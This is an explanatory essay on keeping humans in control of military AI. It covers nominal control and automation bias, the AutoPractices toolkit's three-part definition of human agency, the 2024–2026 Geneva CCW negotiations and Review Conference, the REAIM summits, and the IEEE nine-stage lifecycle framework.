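# Best-practice toolkits for human control of military AI: how experts outside government write them and how they reach international talks

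## What human control means and why principles alone do not secure it

In the debate about military artificial intelligence, human control is the requirement that people rather than machines decide on the use of force. Governments, armed forces and campaigners have argued about it since the mid-2010s, first over weapons that can find and strike targets on their own, and more recently over software that helps officers choose targets. The requirement has wide support, but states have never agreed on how to define it. In November 2026, a UN arms conference ended without a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

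Meanwhile, militaries are using the systems. Since about 2020, researchers, engineers, lawyers and former officers have been writing more modest documents that give practical advice on what a designer, a buyer or a commander should do to keep people in charge. The fullest example is a toolkit published in January 2026 by AutoPractices, a project led by the political scientist Ingvild Bode at the University of Southern Denmark. Much of the case for such advice rests on the finding that having a person press the button is not enough to ensure human control.

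### Two kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. One example is the Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a small expendable aircraft that circles over an area, detects an enemy radar and dives into it. People decide to launch it, but nobody approves the particular radar it attacks. An autonomous weapon system need not contain any AI. Some people count landmines, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

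An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends targets or courses of action, but leaves the formal decision to a person. Blanchard and Bruun describe one use, drawing up target lists. The software compares data on people's daily habits with the habits of people the military already suspects, and flags those who look similar. An officer then decides what to do about the people flagged.

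Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank will attack it unless something intervenes. If a decision-support system makes the same error, someone has to believe it and act on it before anyone gets hurt. That extra step looks like a safeguard, but decision support affects much more of the targeting process. An autonomous weapon operates during the attack, while decision-support software can also shape the choice of targets beforehand and the assessment of damage afterwards, and so influences what information the officer sees.

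The line between them can depend on a setting. The operator of an American Patriot missile system decides whether to engage a target in manual mode, but the system engages by itself in "auto-fire" mode. Outsiders may not be able to tell which mode a unit used. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used a Turkish loitering munition, the Kargu-2, to attack without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator carries out every mission, although it had earlier advertised the system as having both autonomous and manual modes.

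### Why a person's presence is not enough

Military writers usually describe the human role by its place in a decision "loop". A person in the loop must authorise each use of force. A person on the loop supervises and may have a short time to veto an attack. When the person is off the loop, the system finds and attacks targets with no human involvement.

Militaries have the longest experience of this in air defence. In the 1960s they feared that low-flying anti-ship missiles would arrive faster than crews could react, and designers began to automate more of the work. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) traces how crews went from controlling a weapon to supervising one. In the French Crotale system, for instance, software detects and tracks targets, and the operator has limited time to override it. Such operators may have little to do for long stretches and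 then a couple of seconds to decide, using a machine whose behaviour they may not fully understand.

Bode counts these difficulties among the factors behind the shooting down of three airliners (Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020) and two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These cases show that a crew can be present and formally in charge and still not prevent a disastrous shot. But all five were chosen because they went wrong, so we can't infer from them how often supervised systems fail or whether crews with less automation would have done better.

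At UN exchanges in Geneva in June, Bode (2026) described the general problem as nominal human control, in which people appear to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to perform them.

Suppose a decision-support system proposes targets to an operator in a headquarters. A building appears on her screen, marked as a temporary enemy command post, with buttons to approve or reject the target. She has ten seconds, which is enough time to read the label and glance at an image, but not to find out what evidence the label is based on or compare it with another source. If she approves, the log will accurately record that a human authorised the strike, even though her control was only nominal.

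Even with ten minutes to decide, the operator may still approve because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and miss its errors. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) calls it one of the best-documented biases among people who work with such systems, and cites research showing that it grows under pressure and stress. So a longer deadline would remove one cause of the operator's failure but might not reduce the other. She would probably still be blamed. Bode uses the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, because others treat her as the one who decided although she had limited influence over the process.

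### Human agency, and what the change of word costs

The AutoPractices team wanted a definition of what the operator is missing. In the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), as the toolkit is called, they define human agency as a capacity with three parts:

1. to understand what a system does, and reasonably foresee its effects, in the context where people use it;
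2. to deliberate and choose a suitable action in time;
3. to act in a way that can affect the system's use.

They arrived at this by reviewing the literature and collecting the elements that kept recurring, according to Nadibaidze (2025) in *Map of Practices*, an interim document from the same project. The three parts are joined by "and", so the whole fails if any one of them is missing.

The operator can lose any one of these three while keeping the other two. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), a blog post from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a system that identifies temporary command centres but whose training data do not sufficiently reflect local religious or cultural practices. The system may misread a peaceful gathering as enemy activity. If nobody has told the operator about this weakness, she lacks the understanding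 she needs and will reason from a false premise, even if she is careful and has plenty of time and a working "reject" button.

In a second version, she knows about the weakness. She sees that people have been arriving at the building on foot, suspects a religious gathering and wants to check with someone who knows the town. But the second part fails, because the ten seconds leave her no time to ask.

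In the third version she has both the knowledge and the time. She concludes that the gathering is peaceful and presses "reject". The item vanishes from her screen, but another unit has already received the same recommendation and she has no way to send it her objection, so her good judgment changes nothing. Bode's definition of nominal control, which lists time, information and mental capacity, does not obviously cover this case. The three-part definition does, which is a point in its favour. It also helps diagnose the problem, since training would help the first operator, a slower pace the second, and only a change in procedure or authority the third.

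In the 2025 brief on human-machine interaction, Bode prefers "agency" to "control" partly because the debate about control began with the last moments before an attack, and thinking in terms of loops still draws attention away from earlier work such as preparing data. This reason seems weak to me because, as Bode acknowledges, other writers have already extended "control" to cover a system's whole life.

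 A broader use of the old word would answer it.

The second reason is that "control" suggests a one-way relation in which a person directs a tool. Bode argues that the tool also influences the person, because software that filters and ranks information changes how its users think and what they notice. A definition that starts from the person's capacities at least makes that change visible. The toolkit also applies the definition to everyone involved with a system, including its designers and buyers, although some of the experts the team consulted thought the wording still sounded as if it were about the moment of use.

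Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood (2026) suggests this is probably because some states had come to find the original term too political. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still uses the older term, including in the full headline of its 18 November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

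Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, sees meaningful human control as a relation between people and what the machine ends up doing. People can establish that relation in advance. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night when farmers are at home. Wood counts this as meaningful control, even though nobody watches the weapon after launch, because human decisions about place, time and type of target have settled what it can hit. Human Rights Watch has insisted on human control over individual attacks, but Wood objects that this standard would rule out anti-missile defences that armed forces have used for decades.

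Wood's argument depends on the commander knowing the weapon's limits and on the farmers staying at home, so it needs something like the first part of the AutoPractices definition. Wood also accepts that control can be grossly negligent, since someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air still controls the rifle. Control in this sense does not guarantee good judgment, but the older term, "control", does draw attention to the result. A ministry could show that its staff are well trained, have time to think and have a say in how a system is used, without showing that the weapon hit what somebody meant it to hit. The AutoPractices team still uses the older term too, and in places writes "human control/agency".

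### Law, principles and practical guidance

Three kinds of text deal with all this, and they differ in what they oblige anyone to do.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to attacks that involve AI. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. But these rules are general, and Nadibaidze notes that as of July 2025 no binding international rules dealt specifically with military AI.

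Political principles are commitments that do not legally bind the states that make them. They include the eleven guiding principles that the UN expert group adopted in 2019 and the documents from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) describe these principles as overlapping lists.

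Practical guidance sets out who should do what, and when, but it is not binding. The AutoPractices toolkit warns readers not to confuse its best practices with legal obligations. It also assumes that its users are acting in good faith, so a government that wants only the appearance of control will get little from it.

The authors give two reasons for writing guidance without waiting for states. They do not expect detailed international rules soon, and they think everyday practice is already settling what counts as human control through what Bode calls social norms, or unwritten understandings of what is appropriate. On this view, decades of air defence have taught militaries to accept a few seconds of supervision as human control. The inference is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence, because a navy that accepts hurried supervision against an incoming missile does not necessarily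 accept it for a strike on a building full of people.

Still, a principle gives staff little to set against such habits. Take the shortest version, "retain human control", and suppose that a defence ministry has adopted it. A programmer who is building the operator's screen still has to ask:

- Will the screen show only the recommendation, or also the data behind it?
- How will the operator notice that the system is not working as planned?
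- Which gaps in the training data must the team write down, and who has to read that record?
- Does "reject" stop the strike, or only clear the screen?

A procurement officer has other questions:

- Who will test the vendor's claims independently, and in what conditions?
- How many errors, and of what kind, are too many?
- Have the people who will use the system tried it?
- How long may a unit use it before someone tests it again, and what happens after an update?

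And a commander:

- Where, when and against what kinds of target may the unit use the system?
- How long must an operator have for each recommendation?
- Which other source must she check before approving?
- Who may switch the system off during an operation?

Some of this vagueness is useful, because a ship under missile attack and a target list that analysts compile over weeks need different answers. A principle that fixed the number of seconds would be wrong for one of them. But somebody has to supply the answers, and the early ones limit the later ones. A commander can order operators to examine the evidence behind each recommendation only if the programmer has made that evidence available and the procurement officer has bought a version of the system that includes it. One AutoPractices collaborator said that if people do not exercise agency at the earlier stages, "it might be too late"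 by the time of use.

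## What governments have agreed, and how they agree it

Governments have argued over the same questions since 2014, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty from the early 1980s with separate protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Some also meet at summits outside the UN, where each government can choose whether to sign the final text. Neither route has yet produced a binding rule on human control, but the Geneva talks have produced a fairly detailed draft. Its history shows how practical advice fares when 128 states all have to accept it.

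### The expert group and its rules

After three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, the parties to the convention set up the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The name is a little misleading, because the members are governments, represented by diplomats, lawyers and officers. Any party to the convention may take part.

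The group's most recent mandate ran from 2024 to 2026. The parties set it out in paragraph 20 of the report of their 2023 meeting, reprinted in United Nations (2025). The group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". "Elements" meant building blocks, so the group was not yet drafting a treaty. The final phrase left open whether the instrument would be a binding protocol or a political declaration. A government could therefore work on the text for three years without conceding that it wanted new law.

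Consensus means that a decision passes if no party objects. One state can therefore block a text that the other 127 want, and Creutz (2026) points out in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* that a single great power can do this. The push for a ban had already failed this way at the convention's 2021 Review Conference. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel were among the opponents, according to Kahn (2021) in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*.

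The rule also affects the drafting. The group's working draft began with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A delegation that had accepted a clause in March could reopen it in September, or withhold its agreement until it got a change it wanted elsewhere in the text.

Outsiders, including the ICRC, UN bodies, campaign groups and academics, can speak but have no part in the decision. When the final session opened on 31 August 2026, Russia's delegate accepted the rules of procedure on the understanding that outside organisations would not "politicise" the work or accuse any state party, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). If they did, the arrangement would lapse. Campaigners had to take that into account if they wanted to describe how a particular army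 had used a particular weapon. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had consulted observers separately in June. In the last week he moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal evening meeting.

### From eleven principles to a draft instrument

The group's first substantial product was the eleven guiding principles it adopted in 2019. Under one, people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Another covers "human-machine interaction" but leaves open what form it should take and when in a weapon's life it should happen.

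In 2024 the chair proposed a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as delegations commented on it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. That leaves out most decision-support software, so the talks do not cover an operator who has ten seconds to approve a building as a target, even if she has little control over the decision.

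For the weapons it covers, the December draft goes well beyond a principle. It states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep their use and effects within international law, and lists measures by which states "should" ensure it:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
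- no significant change to the mission's parameters without human intervention, including change through machine learning during the operation;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and a restriction to military objects.

Other parts of the draft cover testing in realistic simulations, training, understandable interfaces and bias in data. A commander could apply the draft's measures in practice. Wood's commander, for example, uses the same limits on area and duration when he keeps an anti-tank weapon away from farmland.

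It contains no numbers, though. The ICRC's delegate pointed out to the group in September 2026 that the measures set no maximum area or time. The only guidance on automation bias is that states should take measures to prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible", and a programmer can't learn from this what to put on the operator's screen.

### How the clause on human control changed

The earliest version of the clause was in some ways stricter. The July 2024 draft, quoted in comments by the campaign group Article 36 (2024), used the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". Its definition also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", so a state could not have exempted a weapon from the rules just by requiring someone to press a button after activation. The December 2025 definition does not include this wording.

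The legal force of the clause also changed. According to Digital Watch, in November 2024 the draft prohibited the use of these weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement. A year later, a statement that control "is needed" had replaced the prohibition, followed by the list of things states should do. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), the campaign group Human Rights Watch objected that the draft no longer made clear that a lack of control was grounds for a ban.

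Human Rights Watch also complained that the December draft had dropped a requirement that the weapons' effects be "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) records that similar wording was back by July 2026. But the restriction on targets had gone. The ICRC wanted states to limit autonomous weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. The bus is a lawful target only while it is carrying soldiers, and an autonomous weapon could strike it after they have left.

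In the final weeks, the chair suggested replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged delegations to attach "human" to both nouns. The United Nations transcript of the debate records why some delegations wanted the change. Israel's delegate said that the old phrase could be read as requiring continuous human control while the weapon operates. The British delegate argued that human control is only one part of a broader set of controls, which includes the way an armed force governs its equipment, and that human judgment is the part that must remain.

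Greece preferred the old phrase but accepted the new one because its delegate thought the surrounding text made clear that humans exercise the control. So Greece and the United Kingdom supported the same phrase while disagreeing about whether control has to be human. Consensus drafting often leaves such disagreements unresolved. If the group had made the delegates settle the point, one would probably have had to object.

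The chair deleted text when no ambiguous wording was available. The draft had a paragraph under which states "shall" refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he told delegations that some of them rejected "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked making an existing duty look optional. He removed the paragraph and suggested that it might return in later negotiations.

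Texts negotiated in such talks lose precision because every detail gives some government a reason to object, and the others would usually rather drop the detail than lose the text. The measures themselves were disputed in this way. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" and "include inter alia" could make safeguards optional. The ICRC called the measures a minimum that states could not treat as optional. Canada replied, in effect, that they had never been cumulative obligations.

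Still, some of the objections were good. One proposal called for people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout a system's operation. Singapore's delegate replied that nobody could do this in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Bode takes those same few seconds as a warning that control has become nominal, but that doesn't mean a text should promise control that a crew cannot exercise. The ICRC's answer, which is close to Wood's view, was that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which they can do partly in advance, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

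Governments can also be precise when they want to be. On the last day of the session, the chair read into the record how the group understood its definition, going through it almost word by word, according to the United Nations transcript. A weapon counts if it is capable of selecting and engaging targets by itself, whatever its designers intended. A Patriot battery with an auto-fire mode would presumably count even while its crew keeps it in manual mode. The chair also explained that choosing its own targets within a class brings a weapon within the definition, but attacking a particular enemy formation that its users have identified does not. Delegations had asked for this clarification, probably because each needed to know which of its own weapons the text would cover.

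The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to the chair, the report includes a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". This phrase is another compromise, between states that wanted the clause to mention only humanitarian law and states that wanted human rights law to remain relevant. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record its view that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct control.

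According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair called the report "a monumental result" when he presented it to the committee preparing the Review Conference. Austria's delegate regretted the loss of important paragraphs and the fundamental changes that a few delegations had proposed at the last minute, but still thought the common understanding on core elements was significant.

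### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November and had to decide what to do with it. Most of the participating governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. During the conference it counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, a figure JURIST cites. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push.

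The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia held that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Its delegate had told the preparatory committee in September that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide its "specific forms and methods". A government can therefore consistently endorse human control and oppose any common rule about it.

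The week began badly. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, in a dispute over the rights of observers that Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes. The fullest account of the days that followed is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He clearly favours a treaty, and some of what he reports is hallway talk, but he followed the wording closely. It went roughly as follows:

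1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish within a year.
2. By Thursday evening, delegations had put square brackets, which mark disputed words, around all the operative parts.
3. On Friday afternoon the text on the screen was about a "framework protocol", which would mainly specify and codify existing law. Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what that was.
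4. During the night this became a plain "protocol", then an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions but would presumably take the form of a protocol, and then a similar instrument without that presumption.
5. At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

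Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" to the end, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. On Saturday 21 November the conference agreed that the expert group should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide only after the drafting whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

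The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, defended this as a "significant step forward". The claim has some merit, because the new mandate is for the instrument itself rather than elements of one. But the states that refused to negotiate a treaty in 2026 can also refuse to adopt one in 2028, and until then they can veto any sentence in the draft.

### Texts that governments can choose to sign

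No government can veto a text at the REAIM summits, though one that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it. The summits also cover all military uses of AI, including decision-support software. The Netherlands hosted the first summit in The Hague in 2023. China endorsed that summit's Call to Action, which refers to "human oversight of the use of AI systems". More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the Blueprint for Action at the second summit in Seoul in 2024, but China abstained, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

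The organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026, as the Stockholm institute SIPRI notes, and held it in A Coruña, Spain. It produced a text called Pathways to Action, meant to put the ideas of the first two summits into practice. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed it. BTW Media reports that neither the United States nor China signed, and that the text emphasised human control, clear military command and thorough risk assessment.

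The drop in signatures may mean that governments sign principles but back away when the text becomes practical. The change in American policy between the second and third summits could also explain it, and China had already stayed out of the more general text in Seoul. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, offered another explanation, a "prisoner's dilemma" in which everyone would be safer if all sides held back, but each fears falling behind if it holds back alone. A voluntary text does little to ease this fear, because no signatory can count on a rival to do the same.

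The United States launched its own initiative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. On human control, these states undertake that "senior officials effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of military AI. A general could meet this commitment by approving a targeting system once, after careful review, while operators several levels below approve one of its recommendations every ten seconds.

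It is unclear whether the declaration still has much American support. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI in 2025 after backing a similar one the year before, and Klare (2026) notes that it did not attend the UN exchanges in June 2026. Neither action withdraws the declaration, but a voluntary commitment depends heavily on its main sponsor, and the US delegation now warns against creating a global governance regime.

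### What the consent of governments is worth

Despite results like these, it makes sense to work through governments, mainly because armed forces take their orders from them. Only a state can accept a treaty obligation, write it into its own law and answer to other states for breaking it. If a group of engineers recommends that an operator have time to check a target, a ministry can ignore the recommendation. If the ministry's government has ratified a similar rule, the ministry's own lawyers will raise any failure to follow it, and its allies may do so too.

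Words that a government has accepted can be used against it later, even if they have no legal force. Türkiye's statement is good evidence that governments know this. Its delegation recorded, paragraph by paragraph, what it was not agreeing to, even though the text was not binding. Governments don't issue reservations to expert toolkits, because they can ignore a toolkit without consequence.

Agreement between states is also the only way out of the dilemma that Brekelmans described. An army that gives its operators more time may be slower than an enemy that doesn't. It will accept this risk more readily if the enemy has agreed to the same limit and someone can check compliance. Experts who advise one ministry cannot secure that agreement from the other side.

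The Geneva talks also include the states that matter most. Frustrated governments have negotiated outside the convention before, and their treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 are much stricter than anything the CCW had produced, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Løvold concludes from the November result that governments which want rules on AI weapons will have to pursue them elsewhere. They may well get a clearer text that way, but it would cover only the states that already agree. The Geneva talks are slow, but Russia is on record there as welcoming a report that includes control and human judgment. The talks also give Bangladesh and Panama a say in rules for weapons that larger powers are building, which a panel of invited specialists does not.

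The talks are slow. The first informal meeting took place in 2014, and if everything goes well the group will finish in 2028, after which states would still have to ratify whatever they had adopted. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that the convention has not produced a new law regulating weapons in 30 years, although a 2003 protocol deals with munitions that remain after a war. The group spends little of its time in formal session. Under its last mandate it met for ten days a year, and a week's session provided about 30 hours of meeting time, so the 128 states had about 180 hours over three years.

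It is harder to measure how much detail the consensus rule kept out, because nobody knows what a text written without it would have contained. Still, the December draft contains nothing to tell a procurement officer how many errors are too many, how often to repeat a test or who should carry it out. Some of this would be out of place in any treaty. States usually leave such matters to national regulations and military manuals, which someone in each ministry has to write, and on this point the Russian delegate's remark about forms and methods is fairly close to ordinary practice.

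## The IEEE framework: where in a system's life people make decisions

Anyone writing such a manual first has to know whose decisions it should cover. The most detailed list of these decisions comes from a research group at the Standards Association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body best known for technical specifications such as those behind Wi-Fi. In *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024), the group divided the life of a military AI system into nine stages and examined what people decide at each.

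Two of its members, Conn and Bode, explain the purpose in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* (2025). People in the international debate often ask what happens if an AI system misidentifies a target and hits a civilian. That question starts at the point when people are least involved. Conn and Bode would rather ask what happens if a person permits the deployment of a system that then hits a civilian, and who was responsible at each earlier step.

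### The group and its report

Nadibaidze writes that the members had technical, political, ethical, legal and military backgrounds. Bode co-chaired the group, according to a list of expert advisers from HCSS (2024), a Dutch research centre. Ariel Conn had also helped write an earlier IEEE group's 2021 report on autonomous weapons, which the new group used as a starting point.

According to Conn and Bode, the members found that the lawyers and political experts among them knew the international debate but knew less about the technology or the standards that engineers already follow. The engineers understood the technology but not how soldiers would use it later, and they were especially unfamiliar with humanitarian law. Conn and Bode do not explain how IEEE chose the members or how the group settled disagreements, so it is hard to tell how widely engineers outside the group share its view.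 Conn, Bode and Nadibaidze call the framework the most comprehensive of its kind for military systems, but all three belong to the AutoPractices team, which based its own toolkit on the framework.

The report is a white paper, which carries only the authority of the group that wrote it. For an IEEE standard, the association's Standards Board must authorise a project, a balloting group must vote on the text, and the board must then approve the result. IEEE lists no such project or approved standard for this group, although its online library labels the white paper "IEEE Standard".

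A procurement officer can require in a contract that a supplier conform to a standard, such as the one ISO/IEC/IEEE (2026) issued for systems engineering in defence programmes, and someone can then check whether the supplier does. A supplier could also promise to follow the framework's nine stages, but engineers have not voted on what would count as following them.

### The nine stages

Conn and Bode discuss stages 1 and 5 in some detail and call the list as a whole "self-explanatory". It is easier to follow with a case. Suppose that the software that gave the operator ten seconds to approve a building had gone through all nine stages:

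1. Before development, military leaders, manufacturers and perhaps policymakers settle what the system is for and what it must be able to do. If they ask for a new recommendation every ten seconds, they have already set the operator's deadline.
2. During research and development, engineers choose the training data and design the screen, which settles how much of the evidence behind a label she can see.
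3. In procurement and acquisition, officials negotiate the contract. Unless it obliges the supplier to disclose known gaps in the data, her own army may be unable to warn her about them.
4. In testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), testers pick the conditions. If they use rested volunteers who see one recommendation at a time, they won't learn how many errors a tired operator misses.
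5. The group called the fifth stage "considering the human". Instructors and specialists in human-machine interaction decide what she learns and how the system presents information. A course that covers the buttons but not the system's weaknesses gives her little reason to doubt a label.
6. Political and strategic considerations come next. Ministers and senior officers decide whether to use the system in a particular conflict, and may send it somewhere its testers never had in mind.
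7. At the level of operational command and control, a headquarters commander decides who receives each recommendation and who can cancel it. This is where her "reject" either stops a second unit or fails to.
8. In tactical employment, her unit's commander decides how many recommendations she must clear in a shift and whether she may wait for another source. She then approves or rejects.
9. At the end, reviewers decide whether to revise, reuse or retire the system. If they treat every target she approved as a correct identification and retrain the software on those cases, the next operator will inherit her mistakes.

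Some people in stage 1 may not know they are in it. Conn and Bode include university and commercial AI developers who do not expect their programs to be used in weapons. Conn and Bode also count the international debate as part of this stage, because it can prepare governments and manufacturers to assign and record responsibility later.

### Why the stages overlap

The group added five activities that continue through all nine stages. People evaluate legal, ethical and policy concerns; pass on responsibility, accountability and knowledge; attend to training and the fit between user and machine; test, monitor, update and maintain the system; and assess its risks.

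Training and testing therefore appear both as stages and as continuing activities. This makes sense because software changes after delivery. An update in the middle of a campaign sends the system back to engineers and testers while operators are still using the previous version, and their training may no longer match what they see on the screen. People also have to keep passing on what they know, for a similar reason. If engineers know that their data contain few images of religious gatherings, this helps the operator only if the information reaches her through the testers and then the instructors.

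Decisions also may not follow the numbered order. Political considerations come sixth, but a government that pays for a system's development has already made a political choice. A military that adapts a commercial model may be buying something engineers finished before any officer wrote a requirement. Conn and Bode recommend thinking in terms of "policy knots", a concept from computing research that describes how policy, design and everyday use keep changing one another.

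Even specialists who work together disagree about how far the lifecycle follows a fixed order. Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* how they discovered this while preparing an event for the June talks in Geneva. To engineers, the lifecycle is a linear series of phases, with some repetition inside each. Lawyers and political scientists tend to use the word for a continuing interaction between technology, institutions and people, in which no step is ever quite finished. The four of them, an engineer, a lawyer, a political theorist and Bode, want to keep both meanings, and there are practical reasons to do so. A test can keep a bad system out of the field only if it happens before fielding, so some steps must happen in order. But someone investigating a failure will often have to trace decisions back and forth between the stages.

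### How one choice about data reaches a commander

Suppose engineers train software to recognise temporary command posts, using drone footage from an earlier war because analysts have already labelled it. Testers then try the software on more footage from the same war, showing 100 command posts and 100 peaceful gatherings. It flags 90 of the command posts and 5 of the gatherings, so about 95 per cent of its flags are correct. That figure goes into the test report and then into the training course.

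Two years later, the ministry sends the system to a region where people often meet after dark to pray. In the first month there are 10 command posts and 1,000 peaceful gatherings. If the software makes errors at the same rates as before, it flags 9 command posts and 50 peaceful gatherings. About six out of seven flags are now wrong, although nobody has changed the software. The real result would probably be worse, because the old training footage contained few prayer meetings.

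The commander in the field has a report that lists the software's accuracy as 95 per cent. He could order his staff to check every flag against a second source, but this would take up drones and analysts that he needs elsewhere, and the reported accuracy makes the check seem hardly worthwhile. He can't retrain the software, and although he could stop using it, he has no obvious reason to until something goes wrong.

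If a note about the origin of the footage had reached him, he could have acted much like Wood's commander with the anti-tank weapon, keeping the system off during evening prayers or requiring a second source then. The engineers' choice narrowed his options, and a record of it would have restored some of them. Procurement officers, testers, instructors and ministers could all have asked where the footage came from.

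Dorsey and colleagues therefore rely heavily on documentation. They want organisations to record intended uses, operational assumptions, test methods, known limits and how people reviewed the system's output, starting in the planning phase. They also warn that a framework which names stages without specifying meaningful oversight can create an appearance of responsible governance while constraining very little. Records could create the same appearance, since a note about drone footage on page 200 of a file would not have helped the commander.

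### Earlier models and a later one

Lifecycle models are much older than military AI. Dorsey and colleagues describe engineering versions that cover planning, design, development, deployment, operation, maintenance and decommissioning. Most of the decisions that ministers, headquarters and operators make would fall under one stage, operation.

In 2020, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *The Human Element in Decisions about the Use of Force*, by Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli. It sets out the human decisions behind a use of force in an infographic known as the Iceberg. Conn and Bode consider it one of the most detailed earlier accounts, but point out that it begins when political leaders consider using a system that already exists. In the case of the drone footage, it would start with the ministry's decision to send the software abroad, two years after the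 engineers had chosen the data. The IEEE group covered both development and use, and split the engineers' "operation" stage into political, operational and tactical stages.

The framework's division into stages also suits people with other priorities. In *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy* (2025), retired US Air Force lieutenant general Jack Shanahan recommends that the Pentagon use nearly identical stages. He wants human judgment to remain at the core of decisions, and he opposes using any advanced AI system for the first time in combat. But his main argument is military advantage over China and Russia, and he expects people's ability to intervene during operations to become "increasingly limited". A ministry could follow all nine stages conscientiously and still produce a weapon that leaves its operator almost nothing to do.

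### Who answers for an early decision

Conn and Bode argue that human control is more possible earlier in a system's life, since these systems are most autonomous when in use. This is true of control over the software, because engineers can change almost anything about it, while an operator may have only two buttons. But the engineers don't know the town, the date or who will be in the building. They influence how the system treats gatherings in general and have no say in whether anyone fires at a particular one. The ICRC reads humanitarian law as requiring control over the effects of a particular attack, and much of what determines those effects is still undecided on the day. Early decisions therefore limit control more than they determine it, and Conn and Bode themselves insist that political and military leaders must remain responsible for the use of force.

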